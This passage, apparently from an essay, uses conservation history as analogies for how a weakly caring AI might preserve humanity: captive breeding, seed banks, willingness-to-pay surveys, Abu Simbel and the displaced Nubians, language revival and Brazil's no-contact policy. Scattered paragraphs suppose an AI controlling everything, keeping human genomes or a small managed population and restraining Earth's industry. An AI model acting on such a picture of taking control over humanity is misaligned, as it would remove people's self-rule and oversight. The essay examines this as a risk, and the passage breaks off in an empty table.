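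| Godefroid and colleagues | No single test; they measured survival, flowering and fruiting | On average 52% survived, 19% flowered and 16% fruited |

The condor would still fail Beck's strict standard, because fewer than 500 birds live in the wild and staff treat them for lead poisoning. Fischer and Lindenmayer found that nobody had reported a clear outcome for almost half of the projects, and that releases of wild-caught animals succeeded more often than releases of captive ones (31% against 13%). Some of that gap may reflect worse prospects for the species that end up in zoos.

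Smith and colleagues followed whole species instead of projects. They found 95 that had survived only in human care at some point since 1950. By 2022, 12 had wild populations again, 11 had died out and 72 were still in care. People had tried to return 43 of the 95 to the wild and had succeeded with 12, or about 28%. Some of the other attempts are recent, and Père David's deer is counted as still in care although there are thousands of them. Nobody had tried to return 41 of the surviving species, 30 of which are plants.

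One quick success was the Yarkon bream, a small fish from Israel's coastal streams. During a drought in 1999, people took 150 of them into captivity days before the last of their habitat dried out. Releases began three years later, alongside work to restore the streams, and the wild population is now growing.

Three of the 11 that died out had almost no chance by the time people took them in. Only one Pinta giant tortoise and one po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird, ever reached captivity, and the three whiptail skinks that people caught on Christmas Island were all female. Others had more individuals alive but still died out. An unidentified disease killed the last members of a South American river snail species, and fungal infections killed the last seedlings and cuttings of the St Helena olive. The Catarina pupfish, from a Mexican spring that had dried up, was divided among several keepers who each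 had only a few, which probably kept anyone from noticing how badly the whole population was doing.

A reintroduction can also fail. Wyoming put black-footed ferrets back at Meeteetse in 2016. Plague cut them to one confirmed animal by 2020, managers released more, and plague struck again in 2023. Surveyors spent a couple of hundred hours there in 2026 without seeing a ferret (Koshmrl, *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*, 2026). The species is doing better at Shirley Basin, also in Wyoming, according to Koshmrl's *Black-footed ferrets aren’t thriving anywhere* (2026). Frozen cells can't do much about plague unless someone finds or engineers resistance to it. Willa's living descendants are too valuable to release for now, so the plan is to release their offspring instead, as Ryan Phelan of Revive & Restore explained in WKNO's *Clones of endangered ferrets offer path to recovery, scientists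 say* (2026).

### When the keeper stops

Storage is cheap, but somebody has to keep paying for it and checking it. During the siege of Leningrad, staff at the Vavilov Institute guarded a huge collection of edible seeds and tubers, and some of them starved to death rather than eat it. Few collections can count on such dedication. In Afghanistan, looters emptied the country's stored seed onto the floor because they wanted the jars. War has also reached gene banks in Iraq, Ukraine and Sudan.

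Neglect is less dramatic but probably does more damage. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has found that many gene banks lack the money and staff to keep their seed viable, so samples are probably dying in storage.

Collections in rich countries are at risk too. The US National Plant Germplasm System holds more than 600,000 samples of crops and their wild relatives. In February 2025 the Department of Agriculture dismissed some of the people who look after them, as part of government-wide dismissals of employees on probation. In March a federal employment board ordered the department to take back nearly 6,000 dismissed workers for 45 days. Frozen seed can survive a disruption like that. Apple varieties are more vulnerable because they don't breed true from seed, so curators have to keep them as living trees, which need pruning and protection from disease every year. The government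 was cutting staff for reasons unrelated to the collection, not because it no longer wanted crop diversity.

People have already tried preserving human bodies by freezing them, with mixed results. James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, became the first person frozen in the hope of later revival when he died in 1967. His family kept paying for his storage and moved him several times, and he is still frozen. Robert Nelson, who had helped to freeze him, kept other bodies in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Some of the relatives stopped paying, Nelson ran short of money for liquid nitrogen, and by the end of the 1970s nine bodies had thawed. It is doubtful that anyone could have revived them even if they had stayed frozen.

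A second keeper can make a collection much more likely to survive. If a single keeper has a 1% chance each year of letting a collection die, the collection has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If another keeper has a full copy, and each can replace the other's losses within a year, the collection disappears only if both fail in the same year, and its chance of lasting a century rises to about 99%. This assumes that the two fail for unrelated reasons. Svalbard could help ICARDA because the war in Syria did not affect the vault in Norway.

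An AI could make any number of copies of human genomes or brain scans, which would protect them well against fires and broken hardware but not against a change in the AI's preferences, since the same AI would keep every copy. An Earth left alone would also depend on the AI, because the AI would have to keep restraining its industry. Still, if the AI forgot about the people there for fifty years, they would grow their own food and raise their own children, provided it did them no harm.

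### Which losses better technique could prevent

Zoos know how to slow inbreeding. Managers pair the animals with the fewest relatives in the population, and they can freeze sperm so that a male can father young long after his death. The ferret programme has produced kits from sperm about twenty years old. But zoos often don't follow their breeding plans. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of North American breeding programmes in which zoos carried out 57% of the recommended transfers between institutions and only 20% of the recommended matings. Animals don't always cooperate, but a keeper with more money and attention could do much better.

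Training can restore some behaviour. Conde and colleagues describe how staff exercised Puerto Rican parrots in an aviary and taught them to respond to predators before release. Condor keepers put up dummy power poles that give a mild shock. Ferrets now spend time in outdoor pens with burrows and live prey, which improves their chances of survival. Some young honeyeaters have learned something close to the wild song from wild-born males, but this teaching requires living wild-born males or good recordings.

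The third claim in the argument about AI was that whatever people keep ex situ loses much of what it had. I think that is mostly false for crop seed in a well-run bank. It is truer of captive animals, though how much they lose depends heavily on the size of the population and the care it gets. A frozen cell keeps only the genes. The clones of Willa, who died in 1988, have her DNA but none of what she had learned. That loss hardly matters to the ferret programme, which wanted her genes, but it would matter a great deal to a person. A brain scan might keep far more, if it captured someone's memories and an AI chose to run it.

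Many of the losses in zoos and seed banks come from small budgets, too few staff and gaps in biological knowledge. An AI with far better technology might avoid most of these losses, so the record of dead snails and inbred doves is weak evidence about how well it could keep people. Better technology would help less with the loss of independence. A managed human population could be healthy, numerous and genetically diverse, but it would still not run its own affairs.

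## Surveys and experiments: what people want preserved

Whether a healthy captive population counts as a success depends on what its keepers wanted. The rule for a weakly caring agent represents this with the term V, which measures how fully an option satisfies the agent. Nobody can measure V for a future AI, but economists and psychologists have tried to measure something like it in people, mostly by asking them.

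### Asking people for a price

The survival of a species has no market price, so economists estimate its value by asking people about a hypothetical purchase. In this method, called contingent valuation, respondents read about a species, a programme that would help it and a way of paying, such as a tax. They then either state the most they would pay or say yes or no to a given price. In the yes-or-no version, each respondent is randomly assigned one of several prices. Plotting the share who accept at each price gives a curve, and the area under it is the average willingness to pay.

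A choice experiment instead asks people to pick between packages that differ in several features, including cost. *Household willingness to pay for forest ecological restoration in giant panda habitats* describes one with 474 rural households in Sichuan, China. The households preferred packages with more forest restoration, more biodiversity, corridors for pandas and lower costs. Analysts can use the preference for lower costs to estimate how much households would pay for each of the other features.

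The same method could estimate how much people would pay for a species to live in the wild rather than only in captivity. In an invented example, people's choices fit a score that adds 0.9 if a species survives and 0.6 if it lives in the wild, and subtracts 0.03 for each dollar of cost. Survival alone is then worth 0.9/0.03, or $30, and living in the wild is worth another $20. Keeping the species only in captivity would give these people $30 of the possible $50 in value, or 60%.

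### What people say they would pay

Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues (2019), in *The worth of wildlife*, pooled 109 estimates of how much people would pay to conserve a threatened species, from 47 studies in 19 countries. They tested whether the amount depended on how threatened the species was, whether the country was developed, and whether the questionnaire included colour photographs of the animal. Other pooled results suggest that people would pay more for species that are both charismatic and highly threatened. People in rich countries would pay more than people in poor ones, and visitors to a conservation site would pay more than residents.

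A 1996 analysis by John Loomis and Douglas White is still a useful guide to typical sums. The amount the average American household said it would pay ranged from $6 a year for the striped shiner, a small fish, to $95 a year for the northern spotted owl and the old forest it lives in. Richardson and Loomis later updated the analysis in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* and checked whether surveys from 1995 onwards gave different results from older ones.

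Such sums can't simply be added together across species. The United States lists more than 1,600 of its own species as threatened or endangered, and at $6 each a household would owe over $9,600 a year. A survey about a single species measures what people would pay for it before paying for any others. Economic theory predicts that they would value the next species less, because they would have less money left and would already have bought something similar.

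### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on contingent valuation, so it paid economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Participants read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the American Southwest, and that new rules would make the owners cover the ponds. Different groups were told that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

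| Birds saved each year | Answers used | Average offer | Median offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

People offered a tenth more on average to save a hundred times as many birds, and most of the statistical tests showed no significant difference. The offers varied so widely that samples of this size could have missed a small effect. The team also discarded 29% of the questionnaires, mainly because people gave no figure or refused to pay as a protest. But a large response to a hundredfold change would probably have shown up despite the missing data.

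A second experiment, with 1,607 people, compared a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills with a plan that covered all spills. People offered no more for the larger plan. The form of the question had a much larger effect. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% agreed, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered that much. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys were too unreliable for deciding what a company owes.

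In a 1992 paper, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that results like these arise because people who answer such surveys are paying for the "moral satisfaction" of contributing. In their best-known example, Toronto residents reportedly offered only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in one small area, Muskoka.

This explanation would support the gloomy argument about AI more than any of the spending figures. A person who wants the feeling of having helped can get it almost as well from a small project as from a large one. In the earlier rule, V would be nearly the same for every option, and the agent would choose the one that used the fewest resources and still felt like helping. An AI with this kind of preference might be fully satisfied by storing some human DNA.

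Carson (1997) gives the economists' reply in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He accepts that some surveys are insensitive to scale but blames poor design. Respondents may picture a different good from the one the researcher has in mind, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. If one group hears that buying a habitat will save five species and another hears that it will save two, the second group may reasonably assume that the other three will benefit anyway. Carson cites more than 30 tests that used separate samples, as the bird study did, and argues that insensitivity isn't the typical result.

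He also went back to the graph behind the Toronto example. By his reading, people offered about 50% more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka, and nobody had published a statistical test of the difference. He also replied that economists don't judge motives, so if people would really pay, the value is the same whether they do it to help the fish or for moral satisfaction.

Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Carson had led the state of Alaska's own survey of the damage from the Exxon Valdez. His reply is also compatible with weak concern. A survey passes the test if people reliably pay more for more birds, however small the increase, so an extra five dollars for 198,000 more birds could be enough.

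Respondents in the bird study may instead have cared mainly that ducks go on existing. They were told that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the waterfowl on that migration route, so none of the three versions put a species at risk. Someone with that concern would have had little reason to pay more for the largest number. This reading is only slightly more comforting for humans than Kahneman and Knetsch's. An AI that wanted humanity to exist, but didn't care how many people there were, would keep some people alive, though a small managed population might be enough for it.

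### Alive somewhere, or living free

Most willingness-to-pay surveys describe a programme for wild animals, so they can't separate the wish for a species to exist from the wish for it to live free. Kontoleon and Swanson (2003) came closer to separating the two in *The Willingness to Pay for Property Rights for the Giant Panda*. They asked citizens of OECD countries what they would pay towards buying rights to the habitat that pandas need, and the sum consisted largely of the value that people placed on "naturalness".

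If naturalness makes up more than half of the sum, a panda in a zoo is worth less than half as much to these people as a panda in a forest. In the invented salamander example, Noah stopped buying the freezer once a frozen salamander was worth less than about two thirds of a wild one. People who feel this way about pandas would often pay for habitat even if captivity cost much less. But the panda is the best-known symbol of wildlife conservation, and people may not feel the same about a pond snail.

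People who prefer wild animals don't necessarily object to technical help. Zander and colleagues surveyed Australians about conservation strategies. One of the team wrote on the blog Pannell Discussions (2022) that there was little sign any group rejected efforts to reduce inbreeding, though people engaged with these efforts less than with other strategies. Kohl, in *Public views about editing genes in wildlife for conservation*, analysed a survey of 1,600 American adults. On average, respondents saw more risk than benefit in gene editing, but they found it more acceptable for helping endangered animals survive than for shrinking a wild population. Neither survey included a question about accepting frozen cells in exchange for wild habitat.

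### Whether the promise of a rescue makes extinction easier to accept

The US Interior Secretary's advice to call a biotechnology company about a lost species is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because something promises to limit the damage. Many critics of de-extinction have warned of this risk. In a 2019 survey by Valdez and colleagues, 43% of experts expressed concern about de-extinction's effect on existing conservation work.

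Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on the question. They used answers from 363 Americans recruited online. Each person read about a project that would wipe out a species, either a new port and highway that would destroy the last breeding ponds of the dusky gopher frog, or a desalination plant attached to an AI server centre that would take the last habitat of the salt marsh harvest mouse. Half read that the developers would make up for this by paying to conserve other threatened species. The other half read that scientists would store the animal's DNA and later put it into a related species to make a new version, which they would release elsewhere.

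| Share who agreed | Frog, other species conserved | Frog recreated | Mouse, other species conserved | Mouse recreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project's benefits outweigh the extinction | 36.2% | 36.9% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| The offer makes the developers less blameworthy | 37.3% | 33.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| More projects that cause extinctions would be acceptable | 28.6% | 19.5% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

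None of these differences was statistically significant. On the first statement, average agreement across both animals was about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when the developers promised to recreate the species. With this many people, chance could easily produce that gap. The results make a large effect unlikely, but they are consistent with a modest true effect, such as half a point.

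The lack of a control group limits the result more than the sample size does. Everyone read some offer of compensation, so if both offers made extinction easier to accept by the same amount, the experiment would show no difference. The result does suggest that a promise to re-create the species is no better as an excuse than a promise to look after other animals.

Participants who believed scientists could recreate the species were much more likely to think the extinction justified (51.9%) than those who doubted it or weren't sure (16.7%). Lean and colleagues give two explanations. People who believe in the technology may reason that extinction matters less, in which case convincing more people would do harm. Or people who already wanted the port may find it convenient to believe in the technology. Because the experiment didn't assign beliefs at random, we can't use it to tell the two explanations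 apart. A better test would be to persuade a random half of participants that the method works.

Public discussion is probably strengthening the belief that extinction can be reversed. According to NASW's *De-extinction narratives can change attitudes on conservation*, a researcher named Schnebly reviewed 52 web articles about de-extinction and found that most used words such as "revive" that make extinction sound reversible. The review did not measure how the articles affected readers.

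There is much more research on critics' similar fear that people would stop caring about emissions once they heard of geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate or removing carbon from the air. Lean and colleagues review about a dozen studies and find that most show no such effect. Some show the reverse, perhaps because a drastic remedy makes the problem seem more serious. In a 2017 study by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, however, reading about some ways of removing carbon made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for cutting emissions. In other studies, members of the public expected the technology to lead other people or governments to make less effort. They may be right about governments, which these experiments don't test.

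### Which species people care about

Zoos favour large, charismatic mammals and birds, and American conservation spending partly follows people's fondness for particular animals. Colléony and colleagues (2017) found that an animal's charisma mattered more to people sponsoring animals at a French zoo than whether its species was endangered. Trimble and van Aarde (2010) found a similar bias in research on southern African species, where the average threatened large mammal had more than 500 times as many papers as the average threatened amphibian.

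Relatedness to humans seems to explain part of this. Miralles and colleagues (2019) showed about 3,500 people online pairs of photographs of living things, and asked which one they felt better able to understand and which they would save first. On both questions, people chose organisms less often the more distantly related they were to humans, so chimpanzees ranked high and plants ranked low. Empathy, measured by the first question, levelled off at a low minimum beyond a certain evolutionary distance.

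The experiment on de-extinction is a small counterexample. People were about as willing to accept the loss of the mouse as the loss of the frog, though the mouse is much closer to humans. They had only a short description to go on, and perhaps appeal matters less when people are asked whether a single animal may die out than when someone chooses which animals to ask about.

It is hard to guess how humans would fare if an AI had a similar bias. No AI shares an ancestor with us, but a language model learns from human writing, which is mainly about people. That might make humans the animals it finds easiest to understand, though it wouldn't necessarily find them appealing.

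### Stated sums and real money

In surveys, people offer far more for conservation than their governments spend. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in April 2022, 74% supported scientists' efforts to prevent animal extinctions and 11% opposed them. The Australians in Zander's survey offered many times what it would cost to conserve every threatened species in the country, though the researchers doubted they would actually pay it. Wei (2018) valued China's pandas and their reserves at between $2.6 billion and $6.9 billion a year in 2010, or 10 to 27 times the cost of maintaining the reserves. That total includes the services the land provides as well as people's concern for pandas.

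Researchers have sometimes compared survey answers with what people actually paid. Kevin Boyle, a member of the Exxon-funded team, recalls two such tests in a foreword to the second edition of Desvousges and colleagues. In three experiments with deer-hunting permits, the survey figures differed from actual payments by 25%, 33% and 0%. For strawberries, there was no significant difference between what people said they would pay and what they paid. But hunters and shoppers have bought such things before. There is no usual price for the existence of a frog, so survey errors could be much larger there.

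The surveys are therefore more useful for comparing preferences than for estimating amounts. If people offer more to keep a panda in a forest than just to keep it alive, that is some evidence about what they value, even if every figure is too high. But we can't use the same answers to predict how much habitat anyone will protect.

Exaggeration probably doesn't fully explain the gap between what people say they would pay and what is spent. Survey respondents are asked directly, usually on the assumption that everyone else will pay too. In practice, someone has to propose the tax and win a vote, and a household that pays for the frogs on its own achieves almost nothing. People may therefore care more about wild species than the 0.02% of world output spent on reserves in 2000 suggests. A single AI in control of everything would not need to persuade other taxpayers, so its spending might follow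 its preferences more closely than ours does. Several competing AIs could have the same difficulty that people have.

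## Heritage, languages and peoples: recorded, moved or left in place

Efforts to preserve temples, languages and peoples are closer to the case of an AI keeping humans than captive breeding is. Conservationists don't have to consult the animals they breed, but people have views about how to keep their heritage and can refuse protection that outsiders offer them. In the 1960s, a single dam in southern Egypt led engineers to move temples, anthropologists to record a local culture and officials to resettle the people who practised it.

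### Abu Simbel

Egypt began building the Aswan High Dam in 1960. The dam would raise the Nile by about 60 metres and flood Nubia, a region along the river in southern Egypt and northern Sudan. Ramses II had two temples carved into a cliff at Abu Simbel, in Nubia, in the thirteenth century BC. *The Salvage of the Abu Simbel Temples*, an account of the engineering, explains that the sandstone would soon have decayed under water.

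Engineers proposed several ways to save the temples. A French plan would have left them in place behind a dam of their own, but Time's *Archaeology* noted that the water would get in if the pumps ever stopped. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, preferred an Italian plan to cut the temple out of the rock in one piece and jack it up to the top of the cliff, but couldn't raise the $66 million it would cost. The plan that went ahead, by the Swedish firm VBB, was to saw the temples into blocks and rebuild them on higher ground, at an estimated cost of $36 million.

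UNESCO settled for cutting the Abu Simbel temples into blocks largely because it was cheaper, which supports the second claim better than any of the animal cases. But the method also kept most of what people wanted. Workers sawed the visible surfaces by hand, with cuts no more than 8 millimetres wide and none across a statue's face. They lifted the blocks, which weighed up to 30 tons, by steel bars fixed inside the stone, so no equipment touched the carvings. The rebuilt temples face the same way as before, and the sun still reaches the end wall on two days a year, according to Inquirer's *Effort to save Egypt's Abu Simbel temples in 1960s remembered* (2022). The main loss was the cliff, which artificial hills on concrete domes now replace.

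The final bill was about $40 million. Egypt paid the most, and the United States came second with $12 million. The American share was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the United States held Egyptian pounds that Egypt had paid for surplus American food. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, told Congress that the entire American contribution to the campaign could come from these pounds, of which the US government had more than it expected to need.

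Other governments did much the same. A treaty text on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl (1966), lists their pledges from a 1963 conference. France offered money from French citizens' assets that were blocked in Egypt, Britain promised Egyptian pounds, and Spain would pay from an account it used for trade with Egypt. But Sweden and Italy offered money that Egypt could spend abroad. Cambodia gave a symbolic $5,000, although it had its own monuments to restore.

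Donors also got something in return. Egypt and Sudan offered foreign excavators at least half of their finds, and four small temples went to leading contributors, according to Memoria de Madrid. One is now in a park in Madrid. Another, the Temple of Dendur, went to the Metropolitan Museum in New York (Johnson, 1967, *Statement by the President on the Preservation of the Egyptian Abu Simbel*). Many governments wanted the temples saved, but several paid with money they had little other use for, which is roughly what one would expect from a weak preference.

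### What the donors' concern left out

The same water covered the Nubians' villages. *The Nubians of Egypt* reports that about 50,000 people had to move in Egypt in 1963 and 1964, while the Carnegie Endowment puts the number at 135,000. In Sudan, some 54,000 had to move, according to Global Voices' *Sudan’s sunken heritage* (2025).

Kennedy's letter discusses the temples and the unexplored archaeological sites at length but doesn't mention that anyone had to leave. Carruthers (2022), in *Who is UNESCO really for?*, reports that the head of UNESCO's cultural department said it was interested in monuments and not men.

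When British officials planned the first Aswan dam in 1898, they limited its height after a French outcry about the temples at Philae, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Egypt’s Aswan Dam Washed Away Nubian Heritage*. For a few years, the lower dam also spared some of the villages around the temples, much as a reserve for a popular animal protects the frogs that live in it. Later governments raised the dam twice, and more Nubians had to move uphill or leave for the cities.

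In the 1960s Egypt moved its Nubians to a project of about 12,000 houses near Kom Ombo, north of Aswan. The scholar Menna Agha describes the project as planned without them. Elshenawy's *The Political Culture of Young Nubians in Egypt* lists poor housing, inadequate compensation, and trouble with crops and livestock. Sudan sent most of its Nubians hundreds of miles to the south-east. Some people in Wadi Halfa refused to go and lived in shelters made of railway sleepers. From 1970 the government rebuilt the town above the waterline.

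Egypt had promised the Nubians compensation and, eventually, land near their old homes. Its 2014 constitution ordered the state to return them within ten years, but a decree that year turned 16 border villages into military territory. In 2017 the authorities arrested 24 Nubians who had marched and sung for the right to return, according to The World (2017). The state has also offered money, including 225,000 Egyptian pounds for a house. Committee for Justice's *Nubian compensations not a substitute for their right to return and development* calls such measures a way around the right of return. In August 2026, a Nubian woman whose family came from two of the old villages wrote that the government had still done nothing to meet the constitutional deadline (Al Manassa's *On Nubian memory, constitutional promises, and the right of return* (2026)).

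Nubians disagree about whether to go back. Elshenawy cites a survey in which 55.3% were in favour, while the rest felt settled where they were. Old Nubia was poor and isolated, and many people had always left it to find work. The new villages offered better schools and jobs, but the Nubians had no say in whether they moved.

The donors can fairly say that they couldn't have stopped the dam. The UN's new World Food Programme also gave the Nubians some help, making the resettlement in Sudan one of its first projects. But nobody launched an appeal for their homes on the scale of the temple campaign. The $40 million spent on Abu Simbel comes to about $800 for each of the 50,000 Egyptians who moved, or several years' average income in Egypt at the time.

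The donors valued the temples because they came from ancient Egypt, regardless of who lived next to them. An AI could care about humanity in the same way. It might preserve the buildings, paintings and mathematics perfectly and still have no reason to do anything for the people.

### Salvage ethnography

From 1960 the American University in Cairo sent anthropologists to Nubian villages to record how people lived there. This was salvage ethnography, the recording of a culture that researchers expect to vanish. The findings were supposed to guide the Nubians' resettlement, but according to The Cairo Review's *Remembering Nubia*, the authorities didn't use them.

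One of the anthropologists, Fadwa El Guindi, went to the village of Dahmit in October 1962, less than a year before its evacuation. Women there told her about beings who lived in the Nile and governed fertility, marriage and health. She later wondered in a paper whether people's attachment to these beings would make it harder to adjust to new villages without direct access to the river. The survey team had therefore found a likely problem with the site, but the state moved people there anyway. Research continued in Kom Ombo until 1975, according to the American University in Cairo's *Documenting Nubian Culture and Traditions*.

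The practice was much older in North America. In 1911 a man anthropologists called Ishi walked out of the hills near Oroville, California. He was the last known survivor of the Yahi, most of whom settlers had killed. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber and his colleagues gave him a home in the University of California's museum in San Francisco. There he showed visitors how he made arrows, and he recorded songs and stories on wax cylinders. He reportedly turned down an offer to go elsewhere. He died of tuberculosis in 1916, and doctors removed his brain during an autopsy that Kroeber had tried to prevent. Kroeber then sent the brain to the Smithsonian Institution, which kept it until 2000 and then gave it to Californian tribes with ties to the Yahi.

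Ishi's hosts seem to have been fond of him, and by then nobody could give him back his people. Native Americans' wider criticism is about the many communities that still existed. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, argued in *Custer Died for Your Sins* (1969) that anthropologists built careers on Native communities and did little for them in return. Researchers who expected a culture to disappear also tended to record whatever looked old. The photographer Edward Curtis removed a clock from a picture of two men in a Piegan lodge, presumably because it made them look too modern. Many communities later had trouble accessing recordings of their own relatives, or found that museums were displaying things they considered private.

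Researchers who believed they were recording the last of a people were often wrong. Their belief could also do harm, because a government that expects a people to vanish has an excuse not to protect their land. But some communities that object to how outsiders made these records now depend on them to recover their languages.

### An archive and a spoken language

A linguist with a recorder and some willing speakers can document the main features of a language in a few years. The archive typically holds hours of translated stories and conversation, a dictionary and a grammar. In 2002 the charitable fund Arcadia committed £20 million to such work. The programme it set up has since paid for hundreds of projects, which suggests a cost of tens of thousands of pounds each. Linguists count around 7,000 living languages and consider about 40% of them endangered. Even at £100,000 per language, recording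 all the endangered ones would cost less than £300 million.

Keeping a language in use is much harder to achieve with money, because parents have to speak it to their children. They often have good reasons not to, such as wanting the children to do well at school or get a job in the city. Hawaiian shows what it can take to reverse a language's decline. Schools in Hawaii had taught in English since 1896, and by the early 1980s fewer than 50 children spoke Hawaiian. In 1984 parents and teachers opened a preschool where everyone spoke it, despite legal obstacles, and two years later they got the law changed. A few thousand children now study in Hawaiian. It helped that some elderly speakers and one small island community had never stopped using the language.

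Nobody had spoken the Wampanoag language of Massachusetts fluently for over a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag woman, began trying to revive it in 1993. Surviving texts included a complete Bible, which the missionary John Eliot had published in 1663 with the help of Native translators, and letters, deeds and wills that Wampanoag people had written. Baird studied linguistics at MIT and used related languages to work out the grammar and pronunciation. Her daughter, born in 2004, grew up as the first native speaker in several generations.

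The US government forced the Miami people out of Indiana in 1846, and the last fluent speakers of their language, Myaamia, died in the twentieth century. French missionaries had compiled dictionaries of it around 1700. In the early 1990s the linguist David Costa reconstructed its grammar from these and later records. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, learned the language from Costa's work and taught it to his children at home. In 2001 the tribe and Miami University in Ohio set up a research centre for the language, which Baldwin went on to direct. Many Miami people say Myaamia was asleep, and object to linguists who had called it extinct.

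In both cases, written records preserved enough of a language for people to speak it again, although Eliot was trying to convert the Wampanoag, not preserve their language. But these are among the best-known successes, and nobody has managed anything similar for most languages without speakers. Both revivals also needed descendants who cared enough about the language to work on it for decades, just as the cloned ferrets needed living ferrets to mate with. If an AI kept a complete archive of human languages but no humans, there would be no descendants to revive them.

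Nubian languages are still spoken, but the Al Manassa essay describes Nubian as threatened with extinction. In the 1973 war, the Egyptian army had Nubian soldiers, including the writer's father, speak it as a code that Israeli intelligence couldn't break. She wants schools and universities to teach it.

### Brazil's policy of no contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil's government sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples, groups with no lasting relations with outsiders. Many people died, mainly because they had no immunity to common diseases. Priscilla Oliveira of the Indigenous rights group Survival International says in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* that half of a people commonly died in the first year, even when the expedition brought doctors. Missionaries were still approaching the Zo'é in the 1980s, and a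 quarter of the Zo'é died, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*, though the mission disputes the magazine's account.

In 1987 Funai, Brazil's Indigenous agency, stopped seeking contact with isolated groups. Its field teams now track them from a distance, by the traces they leave in the forest, and try to keep intruders out. Funai has records of 114 isolated groups and has confirmed 29 of them. Survival International counts 196 worldwide, most of them in the Amazon.

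The Javari Valley, where many of the isolated groups live, covers about 85,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Austria. The Kawahiva, who are thought to number a few dozen, have a territory of 4,110 square kilometres in Mato Grosso. Funai confirmed in 1999 that they existed. In 2011 the head of its local team filmed some of them walking through the forest, until a child saw his group and shouted the Kawahiva word for enemy. The government declared the land theirs about 17 years after Funai's confirmation. Teams began marking its boundaries in 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*.

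A group usually has to be confirmed before it gets much protection, and Funai lacks the staff needed for confirmation. Fábio Ribeiro, who runs a monitoring organisation for isolated peoples, calls the backlog of unconfirmed groups very serious in O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025). A Funai official acknowledges the backlog but says many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas. Even so, requests to mine rare earths and other minerals surround 80% of the 55 groups that Funai has confirmed or is studying. The same official expects the pressure to grow because these peoples live where the last untouched natural resources are.

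In practice, no-contact means that outsiders don't start contact, but they don't turn away people who come to them. In February 2025 a young man walked out of the forest into a riverside community in the state of Amazonas because his fire had gone out. He went back with food, but then he, a woman and a baby camped near Funai's staff and accepted help. They were thin and apparently anaemic, so the staff fished for them and gave them vitamins, according to UOL's *Desmatamento se aproxima de povos isolados na Amazônia brasileira* (2025).

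On 16 November 2026, 15 to 20 isolated Awá came to a village of the Guajajara, another people, in the Arariboia reserve in Maranhão and asked for food. The Guajajara gave them yams, but neither group could understand the other's language. Some of the children and old people looked very thin. Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said the visit might be "a call for help", according to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), and the government sent health teams but told staff not to force contact. Local chiefs and residents had outsiders barred from the reserve to keep disease out, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026). Metrotoday's *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (2026) reports that some of the Awá were still meeting the Guajajara as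 of 20 November.

Nobody has established why they came. Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia* cautions that no one has diagnosed malnutrition or shown that the forest was short of food. Intruders are an obvious possible cause. El Pingüino's *Grupo de indígenas awá en aislamiento voluntario sale de la selva* (2026) reports that the reserve covers about 4,130 square kilometres but is surrounded by pasture and illegal logging. The government had removed intruders and was supporting Guajajara patrols to stop them from returning.

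Some anthropologists think the policy is wrong. Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that carefully planned contact with medical care would be better than waiting for loggers to meet them first. The Awá's visit partly supports their argument. But planned contact depends on the government keeping doctors there for years, and the earlier expeditions had doctors too. It also overrides the wishes of people who have mostly shown, by hiding or shooting arrows, that they want to be left alone.

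### North Sentinel Island

The best-known people of this kind live on North Sentinel, an island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman chain. Population estimates range from about 50 to 200. In 1880 a British officer took two adults and four children from the island to Port Blair, where both adults died, and then sent the children home with presents. Indian anthropologists began leaving gifts on the beach in 1967 and handed over coconuts peacefully in 1991, but India stopped these visits later in the decade. The law now forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of the island.

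The islanders enforce this themselves when they can. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for a few minutes and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. He met no one, and Indian police arrested him two days later. Even a visitor who means no harm could cause an epidemic with a single cold.

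India has been less careful with the Shompen, another Andaman and Nicobar people. In 2022 it approved a port, an airport and a town on their island, Great Nicobar. The project would clear about 130 square kilometres of forest. Only a few hundred Shompen exist, and most avoid outsiders. The government says it will not displace them. North Sentinel has nothing a developer would want, but Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

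### What separates the outcomes

| People | How they made their wishes known | Law or allies | Demand for their land | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
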